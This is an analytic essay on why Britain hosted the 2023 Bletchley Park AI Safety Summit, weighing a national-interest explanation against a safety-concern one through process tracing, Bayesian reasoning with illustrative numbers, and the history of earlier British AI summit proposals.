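# British national interest as an explanation for the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

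## The Bletchley Park summit and the two explanations for it

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first international summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It took place at Bletchley Park, the country house north-west of London where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, had announced the meeting in June. By the autumn his government had narrowed it to severe risks from the most capable AI models and left more familiar concerns, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, to other forums. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement on the first day.

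Some observers attribute the summit to people who feared severe risks from AI and persuaded the government to share their view. Others think Britain was pursuing its national interest and would have held much the same event whatever its ministers believed about AI.

### Who came

About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology. China's invitation had been contentious in Britain. Attendees from industry included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that 40 industry organisations attended, half of them headquartered in the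 United States.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists a mix of civil society groups among the guests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League work mainly on harms that AI already causes. The Alignment Research Center, the Centre for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had all worked on severe AI risk or funded such work. Many more groups were not invited. Michael Frank wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that most of the civil society organisations in town that week met separately at the British Library.

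### Frontier AI and the risks in scope

The government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set out the summit's scope. It defined "frontier AI", the key term, as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 therefore drops out of the category as better ones arrive. The UK government's longer discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, gave the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples. It set aside single-task systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, though the introductory paper made a limited exception for specialised systems with dangerous capabilities.

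AI companies were already using the word "frontier". In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with a very similar definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected at the time that this was "an undefinable moving-target term" which left existing models out of regulation.

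The organisers picked out two categories of frontier AI risk. Misuse meant that a hostile person or group might use a model to help mount a biological attack or a cyberattack, or to interfere with critical systems. Loss of control meant that advanced systems might act against human intentions and that people might be unable to stop them. The discussion paper described two routes to loss of control, which could combine. People might increasingly hand over important decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better at making them, and then find the decisions hard to take back. Or a system might act to gain influence and reduce human control, if it had both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures.

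Officials were cautious about how likely these risks were. They wrote that the models of 2023 gave attackers only limited help, that significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained, and that loss of control was a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". They also said that the discussion paper was not government policy.

The scope paper listed three issues that the summit would largely leave out: misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. Ministers' stated reason was that other bodies were already working on them, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7 group of rich democracies, and that Britain wanted to add to this work without duplicating it.

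The two days covered more than the paper did. By Frank's account, delegates discussed four categories of risk, including the spread of AI through society and its effects on jobs, bias and public information. Harris, speaking at the American embassy on the first day, asked whether a faulty algorithm that made a pensioner lose his health cover was not "existential for him". Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, said that nearer-term risks seemed to have been added to the programme late. The term "frontier-safety agenda", meaning an agenda confined to severe risks from frontier AI, therefore describes Britain's choice of topics more accurately than it describes everything people said there.

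### What the participants agreed

The British government published the joint statement of 1 November as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Two weeks earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) had reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept language of this strength. The signatories also affirmed the need to deal with fairness, privacy and bias. They promised to cooperate on research and on "risk-based policies" that each country could fit to its own laws, but set no binding rules.

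On the second day, a smaller group agreed to a plan to test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China was not part of the plan. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credited all 28 governments with this commitment in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), but the official list is shorter. It is unclear how much the plan added. In *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Perrigo (2023) pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models in June, and that Sunak did not explain how the new plan differed.

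Britain's contribution to the testing plan was the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a permanent public body for evaluating advanced models. It grew out of a government team that ministers announced in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding, and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Ministers wanted AISI to have its tests ready in time for the models due in 2024.

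The countries present also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair it. Sunak compared the idea to the international panel that assesses climate science. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. Participants put off the harder proposals, such as requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it.

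### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

Less than a year separated the launch of ChatGPT from the summit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| March 2023 | Signatories of an open letter call for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. |
| April 2023 | The British government announces the Taskforce. |
| May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Hundreds of experts and executives sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. |
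| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit during a visit to Washington. |
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak tells London Tech Week that he wants Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation. |
| July 2023 | Four companies launch the Frontier Model Forum. |
| 4 September 2023 | The government publishes five objectives for the summit. |
| 25 September 2023 | The government publishes the scope paper. |
| 25–27 October 2023 | The government publishes its discussion paper, Sunak announces AISI, and leading companies publish their safety policies. |
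| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The summit meets. |

### The safety-concern explanation

According to the safety-concern explanation, the summit took the form it did because scientists, AI companies, advocates or officials feared severe risks and persuaded the government. Sunak offered a version of this explanation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society six days before the summit. He quoted the extinction statement and conceded that some experts thought such an outcome would never happen. But he argued that leaders had to take the risks seriously and act, because many of the largest AI developers were warning about their own technology.

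Others saw the same cause. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, on the law blog Inforrm, wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action despite his reputation for liking technology. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) placed the June announcement amid panic among policymakers, just after the extinction statement. Cuéllar gave more detail, writing that Carnegie staff had worked with the British government behind the scenes, argued for an international expert panel and for testing before release, and helped to sketch out the institute. Carnegie has a reason to overstate its own influence, but these claims are specific, and internal papers could confirm or refute them.

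Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) gives a hostile version of this explanation, complaining that fringe believers with money from Silicon Valley billionaires had "captured Westminster". The writer deplores the influence that Cuéllar celebrates, but both hold that people outside government, with strong views about where AI was heading, changed what the government did. Kak raised a different objection, telling Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". If she was right, the agenda did come from outside government, but from companies with a commercial interest in it rather than from people who feared AI.

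### The national-interest explanation

Under the national-interest explanation, Britain's own political, diplomatic and economic motives were enough to produce the summit as it was. This suspicion dates from the summit's announcement in June 2023, when The Week's *Rishi Sunak's gambit* reported a "cynical view" that Sunak was looking for some global significance after Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union. Shortly before the summit, Chris Smyth, Whitehall editor of *The Times*, listed three things Sunak wanted from it and judged that "only one of them has much to do with artificial intelligence". The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* lists the other two as proof of Britain's recovery from its post-Brexit troubles and "raw politics". Hardman, in *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?*, tied the event to the country's identity outside the European Union. In *Rishi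 Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, wrote that the effort behind the summit suggested "a PM with one eye on his legacy".

This commentary describes four motives. Britain wanted to show that it could still bring other countries together after Brexit. It wanted AI companies to settle in London, bringing jobs and investment. Sunak, who faced an election due by January 2025, wanted an achievement that people would remember him for. And his government saw a chance for Britain to act as a go-between for the United States and China.

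Few of these writers endorse the national-interest explanation in full. TechHQ's *To summit up* says Britain was only "partly motivated" by the hope of becoming an arbiter between the United States, China and the European Union. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that hosting was self-evidently in Britain's interests. That is a judgement about benefits, and a government can benefit from something it did for other reasons, so Martin could be right even if the national-interest explanation is wrong.

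The government's own statements do little to show which explanation is right, because ministers gave both kinds of reason, often in the same document. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the June announcement, opens with the need to agree safety measures and cites the experts' warning of the week before. Further down, it promotes Britain's AI sector, worth £3.7 billion a year with 50,000 employees, and the country's freedom to act "more quickly and agilely" outside the European Union. In his October speech, Sunak said sharing AISI's work with the world was right both "morally" and "economically", since leadership in safe AI would attract jobs. On the eve of the summit, his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a reception at Google DeepMind that the biggest risk was missing out on what AI could offer. These statements fit either explanation,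 since a government frightened of AI would still have wanted to reassure investors, and one seeking national advantage would still have wanted to sound responsible.

### Two decisions, and what depends on them

Britain decided to host an international summit on AI, and it decided to confine that summit to frontier safety. People who argue about why Britain held the summit often treat these two decisions as one. A country that wants attention, investment and diplomatic standing has an obvious reason to host a summit, but a less obvious reason to choose loss of human control as a subject rather than economic growth, common regulation or the whole range of AI's harms.

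The documents suggest that the summit's focus narrowed after the announcement, or at least that the narrowing became public after it. In June officials said that the summit would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". Safety was already the theme, and they spoke of the most significant risks, but frontier models were only one part of the subject. By 4 September three of the five objectives mentioned frontier AI. Three weeks later the scope paper made misuse and loss of control its two priorities and left bias, misinformation and automation to other forums. The official reason, that other forums already covered those topics, fits both explanations. Someone who feared loss of control would have wanted a forum for it because none existed, and a host seeking a distinctive role would have wanted a subject that nobody else had taken.

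National interest may therefore explain why Britain hosted the summit but not why the summit had the agenda it did. If so, Britain would have held some sort of AI summit anyway, and the people who worried about frontier AI determined what it was about. Their effect would still be large, since AISI's first remit and the subject of Bengio's report both followed from the agenda.

If national interest was enough to produce both decisions, the people who worked to put AI risk before the British government in 2023 changed less than they may think. Britain would still have held a summit on much the same subject without the open letters, the private briefings and the grants behind them. Funders and campaigners who treat Bletchley as proof that such work moves governments would then be drawing the wrong lesson, and might expect too much from the same methods in a country without comparable interests.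 They need to know what Britain would have done if nobody had raised the alarm but Brexit, London's technology companies and Sunak's political prospects had all been the same.

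## How to test whether national interest was enough

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the warnings about AI, and statistics cannot show what caused a single summit. Political scientists often study single events through process tracing. They work out what evidence each rival explanation should have left if it were true, such as meetings, drafts, dates and spending decisions, and then look for that evidence. The method works only if each explanation is stated exactly, and the claim that national interest was "enough" is easy to misread.

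### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if its presence would have brought the outcome about. *Causal concepts* (2013) treats both definitions as counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Many causes in history are neither necessary nor sufficient. A dropped match starts a forest fire only when the wood is dry, and lightning could have started the same fire. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose account Critical Realism Network (2016) summarises, described a cause like the match as an indispensable part of a set of conditions that is sufficient as a whole, although other sets would also have been sufficient. Such causes can more plainly be called "contributing causes".

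According to the national-interest explanation, Britain's interests were enough, in the circumstances of 2023, for it to choose frontier safety. If that is true, fear of frontier AI was not necessary. Conversely, if Britain would not have chosen frontier safety without the fear, its interests were not enough. Researchers can therefore ask either whether interests were enough or whether fear was necessary, depending on which is easier to answer. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, rate counterfactuals about necessary conditions among the most useful for studying single cases.

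Most of the commentary on Bletchley shows only that Britain had motives. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Even a motive that did move Sunak may not have been enough on its own.

For example, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that Theresa May, then prime minister, told the Davos meeting in January 2018 that she was "absolutely determined" to make Britain the place to seize AI's opportunities. Three months later, a House of Lords committee proposed a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. Britain had already voted to leave the European Union, and DeepMind was already in London, but no summit took place for another five years. These interests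 were evidently not enough in the conditions of 2018. A defender of the national-interest explanation can reply that what Britain lacked was ChatGPT, which made AI a subject that world leaders would travel to discuss, and that this did not require anyone to fear extinction.

Even if Sunak's private papers showed that he was truly frightened of AI, that would not settle whether national interest was enough. He might have held the same summit without that fear, because the political advantages would have been the same. Evidence about his feelings helps explain why he acted, but it is only indirect evidence of what he would have done without them.

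### The features to be predicted

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), a standard handbook, advises researchers to avoid predictions that merely restate a theory. "Britain will be seen to act in its interests" is one such prediction, since almost any summit would satisfy it. A useful prediction concerns something that could have turned out differently, and at least five features of the Bletchley summit meet that standard.

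| Feature | What happened | What Britain could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | AI ethics, economic growth or the whole range of harms |
| Guest list | About 150 people from governments, AI companies, research and civil society | A meeting of governments only, or a trade fair |
| China | Attended and backed the Bletchley Declaration, but stayed out of the testing plan | A summit of allied democracies |
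| Outputs | The declaration, the testing plan, a scientific report, AISI and further summits | Investment deals, a treaty or an international regulator |
| Domestic regulation | No new legal duties for developers of frontier AI | A bill to bind those developers |

Some of these alternatives had support at the time. According to Silicon UK, the Lords committee had wanted its summit to set international norms for the design, development, regulation and deployment of AI, a far wider subject than Bletchley's. In June, ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The summit produced neither. Ritchie and colleagues write that hawks in the Conservative Party opposed inviting China, while Sunak's team thought an agreement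 without Chinese support would mean far less.

The absence of new domestic regulation is hard to explain if fear alone motivated the summit. In March 2023 the government's white paper on AI called specific regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, "premature" because it might stifle innovation. By October Sunak was warning that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", yet he still said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". A government that wanted AI companies to settle in London had an obvious reason not to pass new laws. But Sunak's stated reason was that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand, and a government worried about AI might say the same.

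### Hoops, smoking guns and straws in the wind

How much a trace proves depends on what Van Evera calls the certainty and uniqueness of a prediction. A prediction is certain if the trace must exist whenever the explanation is true, and unique if no rival explanation predicts the same trace.

A hoop test checks a prediction that must hold if an explanation is true but could also hold if it is false. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the killing. He is innocent if he was elsewhere, but being there hardly proves him guilty. If worried outsiders persuaded Sunak to host the Bletchley summit, they must have reached him before he announced it on 7 June. This explanation passes, because by Ritchie and colleagues' account the company heads who met him in May discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.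 If the first such conversation had taken place in July, outsiders could not have caused the decision to host, though they might still have influenced the scope that ministers published in September. For the national-interest explanation to hold, the government must have wanted advantage from AI before the alarm of that spring. It also passes, because Michelle Donelan wrote in the March white paper that leaving the European Union had freed Britain to become an "AI superpower".

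In a smoking-gun test, the explanation's prediction is unique but not certain. A suspect caught holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost surely guilty, but not every guilty suspect is caught that way. The equivalent here would be a Downing Street minute, written before the scope was fixed, in which advisers rejected a broader summit because frontier safety would do more for Britain's standing, and treated the danger itself as irrelevant. Such a minute would be strong evidence for the national-interest explanation. Its absence would count for much less, since officials seldom write down that a prime minister wants an event for the sake of appearances. Van Evera describes a similar dispute about what missing records prove, over the Spanish-American War of 1898. Some historians suspect that American leaders conspired to start the war in order to seize the Philippines. Critics reply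 that no diary or archive mentions a plot, and believers answer that good conspirators leave no records.

Most evidence is only what Van Evera calls a "straw in the wind", a trace that is neither certain nor unique. One example is the hope for a global regulator in Britain. A government that wanted prestige would have liked the regulator to be in London, but so would a government that was frightened of AI and trusted its own officials most. The hope slightly favours the national-interest explanation, because fear alone gives no reason to prefer London to Geneva, but it would take many such traces, all favouring the same explanation, to count for much. Van Evera's fourth type, the "doubly decisive" test, is both certain and unique, but he says such tests are rare.

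### A calculation with illustrative numbers

Since Britain made two decisions, to hold a summit and to confine it to frontier safety, the national-interest explanation needs both to be likely. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, set out the rule of probability that applies, the product rule. With the vertical bar read as "given", it yields:

P(frontier-safety summit | interests alone) = P(summit | interests alone) × P(frontier-safety scope | summit, interests alone)

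"Interests alone" means fear of frontier AI played no part in either decision. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Chance of hosting a summit | Chance of a frontier-safety scope, given a summit | Chance of a frontier-safety summit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Two people can agree that self-interest gave Britain an even chance of hosting and still differ threefold on the result because they disagree about the scope. Even when hosting is certain, as in the last row, a low chance of the scope keeps the result at only 0.20. For interests to make a frontier-safety summit more likely than not, both chances must be above one half. If the chance of the scope is 0.6, the chance of hosting must exceed 0.83.

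Most of the dispute is about how likely national interest alone was to produce the summit's focus on safety. Someone who puts the chance at 0.2 might point to the Lords committee, which wanted Britain to bring countries together but chose a different subject. Someone who puts it at 0.6 might argue that safety was the best subject available to a self-interested host in 2023.

These two people may also be imagining different versions of 2023. One may picture ministers who had no fear of AI themselves but knew that famous scientists were warning of extinction, and who could have picked frontier safety because it was topical. The other may picture a 2023 in which nobody issued those warnings, which would have made the subject much less attractive to an opportunist. If a focus on frontier safety is likely in the first case and unlikely in the second, then the warnings helped cause the summit even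 if no minister believed them. Funders and campaigners need the estimate for the second case.

### Bayes' rule and rival explanations

A result of 0.10 is meaningful only when compared with how probable the summit was under another explanation. Any event becomes improbable when someone describes it in enough detail, whatever caused it. If the calculation also included China's presence, the length of the guest list and the choice of a country house, the result would shrink under every explanation. A result of 0.10 therefore does not mean there is a one-in-ten chance that interests explain the summit.

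Bayes' rule makes that comparison. In the form that Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend, it compares two explanations, A and B, in the light of evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The odds of A against B after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if A is true as it is if B is true.

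B has to be a specific rival explanation, not just "A is false". In Fairfield and Charman's example, a suspect's glove at a crime scene is good evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who might have planted it. They also say the explanations should be mutually exclusive. Where two motives may have mixed, they suggest a graded list of hypotheses, from entirely one motive to entirely the other. For Bletchley, A could be that national interest drove both the decision to host and the choice of scope, and B that national interest led Britain to host but fear of frontier AI determined the scope.

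If A and B are equally likely at the start, the evidence to weigh is that Britain hosted a summit on frontier safety. Under B, the chance of hosting is again 0.5 and the chance of that scope might be 0.8, so the chance of both is 0.40. If the chance of both under A is 0.10, the odds become four to one against A. If it is 0.30, they become only four to three against A. The chance of hosting is the same under both explanations, so only the chance of the scope changes the odds. The chance of hosting would matter in a comparison with a third explanation, that fear drove both decisions.

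Fairfield and Charman measure such shifts in decibels, the unit for loudness, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. They treat about 30 decibels as decisive and note that a listener can barely hear a change of three. The two shifts above are about six decibels and one decibel, so the summit's subject is moderate evidence against interests alone for someone who starts from 0.2, and almost no evidence for someone who starts from 0.6. Because evidence differs in strength by degrees, Fairfield and Charman see no need for Van Evera's named tests.

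In their main worked example, Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the repeal of a tax subsidy that benefited the rich in 2005, after blocking repeal several times. One possible explanation is Chile's consensual party institutions, but these had been the same when the right refused. Fairfield and Charman scored the earlier refusals at 30 decibels against that explanation compared with their preferred one, a public appeal about inequality during an election campaign. The same refusals counted for only three decibels against another rival, that the right's wealthy supporters had less at stake by 2005, because that explanation also involved a change. British governments had likewise wanted to lead on AI for years without holding a summit, so that wish alone cannot explain the timing. The evidence is weaker than in Chile, however, because ChatGPT's release changed the value of leading on AI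 just as the warnings were growing louder.

### What the method cannot do

The numbers are judgements. A physicist can use a theory of the instrument to work out how likely each reading is, but a historian has nothing comparable for deciding whether the chance of the summit having the scope it did was 0.2 or 0.6. Fairfield and Charman warn that figures may hide this vagueness behind false precision, and admit that their full analysis of the Chilean case was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They see more value in using the figures to find where two people disagree. *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett's (2022) review of their later book, cites the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's remark that the method exposes judgements researchers had to make anyway.

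Pieces of evidence also overlap. In the Chilean case, a finance ministry official and a former president gave the same account of why the right gave way. Fairfield and Charman counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence because the men had surely talked to each other. The commentators who suspected Sunak of chasing prestige may not be independent sources either, since columnists read one another. Ritchie and colleagues take the story of the May meeting from a 2024 article by Manancourt, so those two accounts also count as one piece of evidence.

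Officials' public statements are also hard to use as evidence. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as the fact that a particular person said a particular thing, and asking how likely that person was to say it under each explanation. The probability that a prime minister would tell the Royal Society the risks were serious is perhaps 0.95 if he was frightened of them, and perhaps 0.9 if he had picked the subject for advantage. On these figures, the speech is evidence for fear over advantage, but by less than a quarter of a decibel.

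A government's politically risky choices are usually better evidence of its motives than its speeches. Inviting China, for example, exposed Sunak to attack from his own party, which suggests that he had a serious purpose. But the invitation doesn't show what that purpose was, because a prime minister who feared an AI catastrophe and one who hoped to mediate between Washington and Beijing would both have wanted China at the summit.

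## Britain's wish to convene after Brexit

Until January 2020, when Britain left the European Union, British ministers voted on the bloc's laws and British members sat in its parliament. Companies outside the bloc have to follow those laws if they want European customers. Ciaran Martin pointed out in his Blavatnik School of Government article on Bletchley that American technology already had to comply with EU rules. Brexit put British companies in the same position. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, British ministers could lobby from outside but had no vote on the text.

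Britain lost its vote in Brussels with Brexit, but it could still influence international rules by gathering other governments, choosing what they discussed and drafting what they signed. It may also have wanted to prove that others would come when it invited them. The convening motive combines these wishes for influence and status, and Britain plausibly had both. A government seeking influence cares most about what a meeting agrees, while one seeking status cares most about who attends.

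Britain kept part of its role in technology diplomacy after Brexit. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, writes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. But neither body makes law for a market as large as the EU's.

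### Evidence that the motive existed

Ministers set out the motive in *The UK's International Technology Strategy*, published on 22 March 2023, eleven weeks before Sunak announced the summit. They wrote that Britain was "using the freedoms afforded by Brexit" to move fast in establishing rules for critical technologies. They hoped to persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules and to "secure influence over shaping international regulations". They also planned the world's most extensive network of technology diplomats. Ministers cared about Britain's standing too, since they repeated a target that by 2030 government polling should show that people saw Britain as one of the top three science and technology nations, and as the leader in Europe.

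When the UK government announced the summit on 7 June, it described Britain as "well-placed to convene discussions on the future of AI", ranked the country third in the world in AI behind the United States and China, and listed its departure from the EU among its advantages. The government also said that the foreign secretary would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July.

Sunak announced the summit in Washington, just before his first White House meeting with President Biden. According to ITV News, he wanted to persuade Biden that Britain should take a leading role on AI. Most of the leading AI companies were American, so a British summit without American support would have achieved little and brought Britain little prestige. Martin presumed that Sunak had also secured American consent before he invited China.

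Several analysts read the summit as a bid for leadership. Olivia O'Sullivan, writing for the foreign-policy institute Chatham House in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), urged Britain to use the occasion to take on a "problem-solving role" in AI governance. Her article is advice, so it is only weak evidence of what ministers wanted, but it shows that foreign-policy specialists saw an opportunity for Britain. Martin called the summit "something of a coup" for Sunak, since few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected the world to let Britain take the lead. He added that Britain had not competed with other potential hosts, and that the alternative to Bletchley was no meeting. If he is right, the role was easy to take, and even a moderate wish for international standing could have been enough to motivate Britain.

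Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, gave Sunak credit for attempting global leadership but doubted that Britain could sustain it alongside the United States, the EU and China. A week before the summit, Kamala Harris had only just confirmed that she would attend, and Ursula von der Leyen had not. Gill also noted that Britain was trying to lead the world's response before it had settled its own. A government that mainly wanted to influence other countries' rules would presumably have finished its own first, so that it had a model to offer. This order of events fits a wish for status better, though it also fits a prime minister who thought the danger was urgent. Gill thought that Sunak should be "taken at his word" that the subject mattered.

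Britain's wish to convene was therefore real and predated the alarm of May 2023. But it does not explain why the summit was about AI, let alone frontier AI. In the March strategy, ministers named AI, quantum technologies, engineering biology, semiconductors and telecoms as five priority technologies. They promised to lead the global debate on ethics in engineering biology, and to lead the world in defining the risks and opportunities of quantum technologies. A summit on either would have satisfied the same wish. ChatGPT had made AI the obvious choice by 2023, but that does not settle what a British summit on AI would have been about.

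### The summit that the Lords proposed in 2018

Five years before the Bletchley summit, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked in *AI in the UK* (2018) what distinctive role Britain could play when others had far more money.

Ministers had said that they wanted Britain "at the forefront of the AI and data revolution". Some of the committee's witnesses took this literally and compared Britain with the United States and China. The chipmaker Nvidia cited $5 billion in AI funding from the government of one Chinese city, Tianjin, and an estimated $20–30 billion from Baidu and Google. More witnesses thought that Britain could not compete on that scale. The committee agreed and dismissed "vague statements about the UK 'leading' in AI" as unrealistic. Its members admired countries that had picked a speciality. Germany had chosen AI for manufacturing, and Canada was trying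 to attract researchers back from the United States.

The committee then considered leadership on the ethics of AI, a role that nobody had filled. Its members argued that the United States was unlikely to take it on, because the Trump administration seemed uninterested and a few powerful companies dominated the American industry. China showed few signs of wanting to limit intrusive uses of AI by the state. Britain had strong computer science, humanities departments with expertise in ethics, law firms that could turn principles into rules, financial technology companies that could test them, the BBC, and a long history of diplomacy. The committee wrote that steering the world away from an AI arms race was "very much in the UK's interest".

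They therefore recommended, in paragraph 403, that the government convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019. It would aim for "a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of artificial intelligence systems", in line with existing international governance structures. They wanted to include all interested governments, companies large and small, academics and civil society, "on as equal a footing as possible", whereas Bletchley's guest list was much shorter.

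The committee's members discussed machines that might far surpass human abilities, but concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They took deliberate misuse more seriously, citing a February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others, and urging researchers to be aware of the danger. They had therefore considered both halves of the Bletchley agenda while thinking hard about Britain's advantage, and chose to emphasise ethics instead. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), which announced the committee's findings, describes putting ethics at the centre of AI as the best way to secure a major boost to the economy.

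The comparison has two weaknesses. The committee's thirteen peers, unlike a government, had no election to win and would not have had to host the event. Britain was also still an EU member in April 2018, and the committee based its case on British strengths and American and Chinese disinterest, not on Britain losing its vote in Brussels. Its proposal is good evidence of what a country in Britain's position might choose to convene people for, but weaker evidence of what Brexit in particular would lead a prime minister to choose.

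Ministers responded in June 2018 with the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). They reprinted the recommendation for a summit, but their two-paragraph reply did not mention one. They said they were already making Britain "a global leader on artificial intelligence" and cited three domestic bodies as proof: a centre for data ethics, a government office for AI, and a council with members from industry, universities and the public sector. They also cited the AI Sector Deal, a package of up to £950 million in support for the industry, including up to £603 million of new money.

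Ministers had a ready-made plan for a global summit in London, supported by arguments from national interest, but did not take it up. Their silence does not show that they considered the plan and rejected it, because they may have had no time for a summit in the middle of the withdrawal negotiations. In 2018 the government seems to have thought that a country led on AI by building institutions and funding companies at home.

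### Johnson's invitation and the gatherings of 2021

Fifteen months later, Johnson (2019), in *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, invited the world to a summit in London the following year to agree "a common set of global principles" for emerging technology. Britain's wish to convene is easy to see in the speech. Boris Johnson compared Brexit to the punishment of Prometheus, whose liver an eagle repeatedly pecked out, boasted that Britain had the biggest technology sector in Europe, and offered its services as "a global leader in ethical and responsible technology".

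Johnson's subject was digital freedom. He talked about household devices that record their owners, cities full of sensors, governments that censor messages as people type them, and algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. Computer Weekly summed up his plan in the headline *PM invites global leaders to discuss ethics in tech*. Johnson mentioned human extinction when he wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future", but he also joked about limbless chickens and then rejected "anti-scientific pessimism". He had a motive to convene other countries, a platform, and the idea of a machine catastrophe, but he did not make the catastrophe his subject.

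The pandemic began within months, and London hosted nothing of the kind in 2020. In 2021 Britain held the presidency of the G7. The presidency rotates, so holding it is not evidence of Britain's ambitions, but the host has considerable control over the agenda. Oliver Dowden, then the digital secretary, chaired a meeting of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers in April. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2021), they agreed to work on supply chains, technical standards, data flows, internet safety, competition, and electronic trade documents. The main text does not mention AI. The leaders who met in Cornwall that June mentioned AI only in reference to the existing Global Partnership on AI, in a passage that Boston Global Forum's *From G7 Summit Cornwall 2021* (2021) reproduces.

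Britain held the Future Tech Forum at the Science Museum in London on 29 and 30 November 2021. About 200 people took part, in person or online. According to the chair's statement, the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021), they included representatives of more than 20 "like-minded democratic countries", and they discussed climate change, health, access to data and the open internet. The UK Government's *UK signs series of international digital agreements at first Future Tech Forum* lists deals with Singapore on digital trade, digital identity and cyber security.

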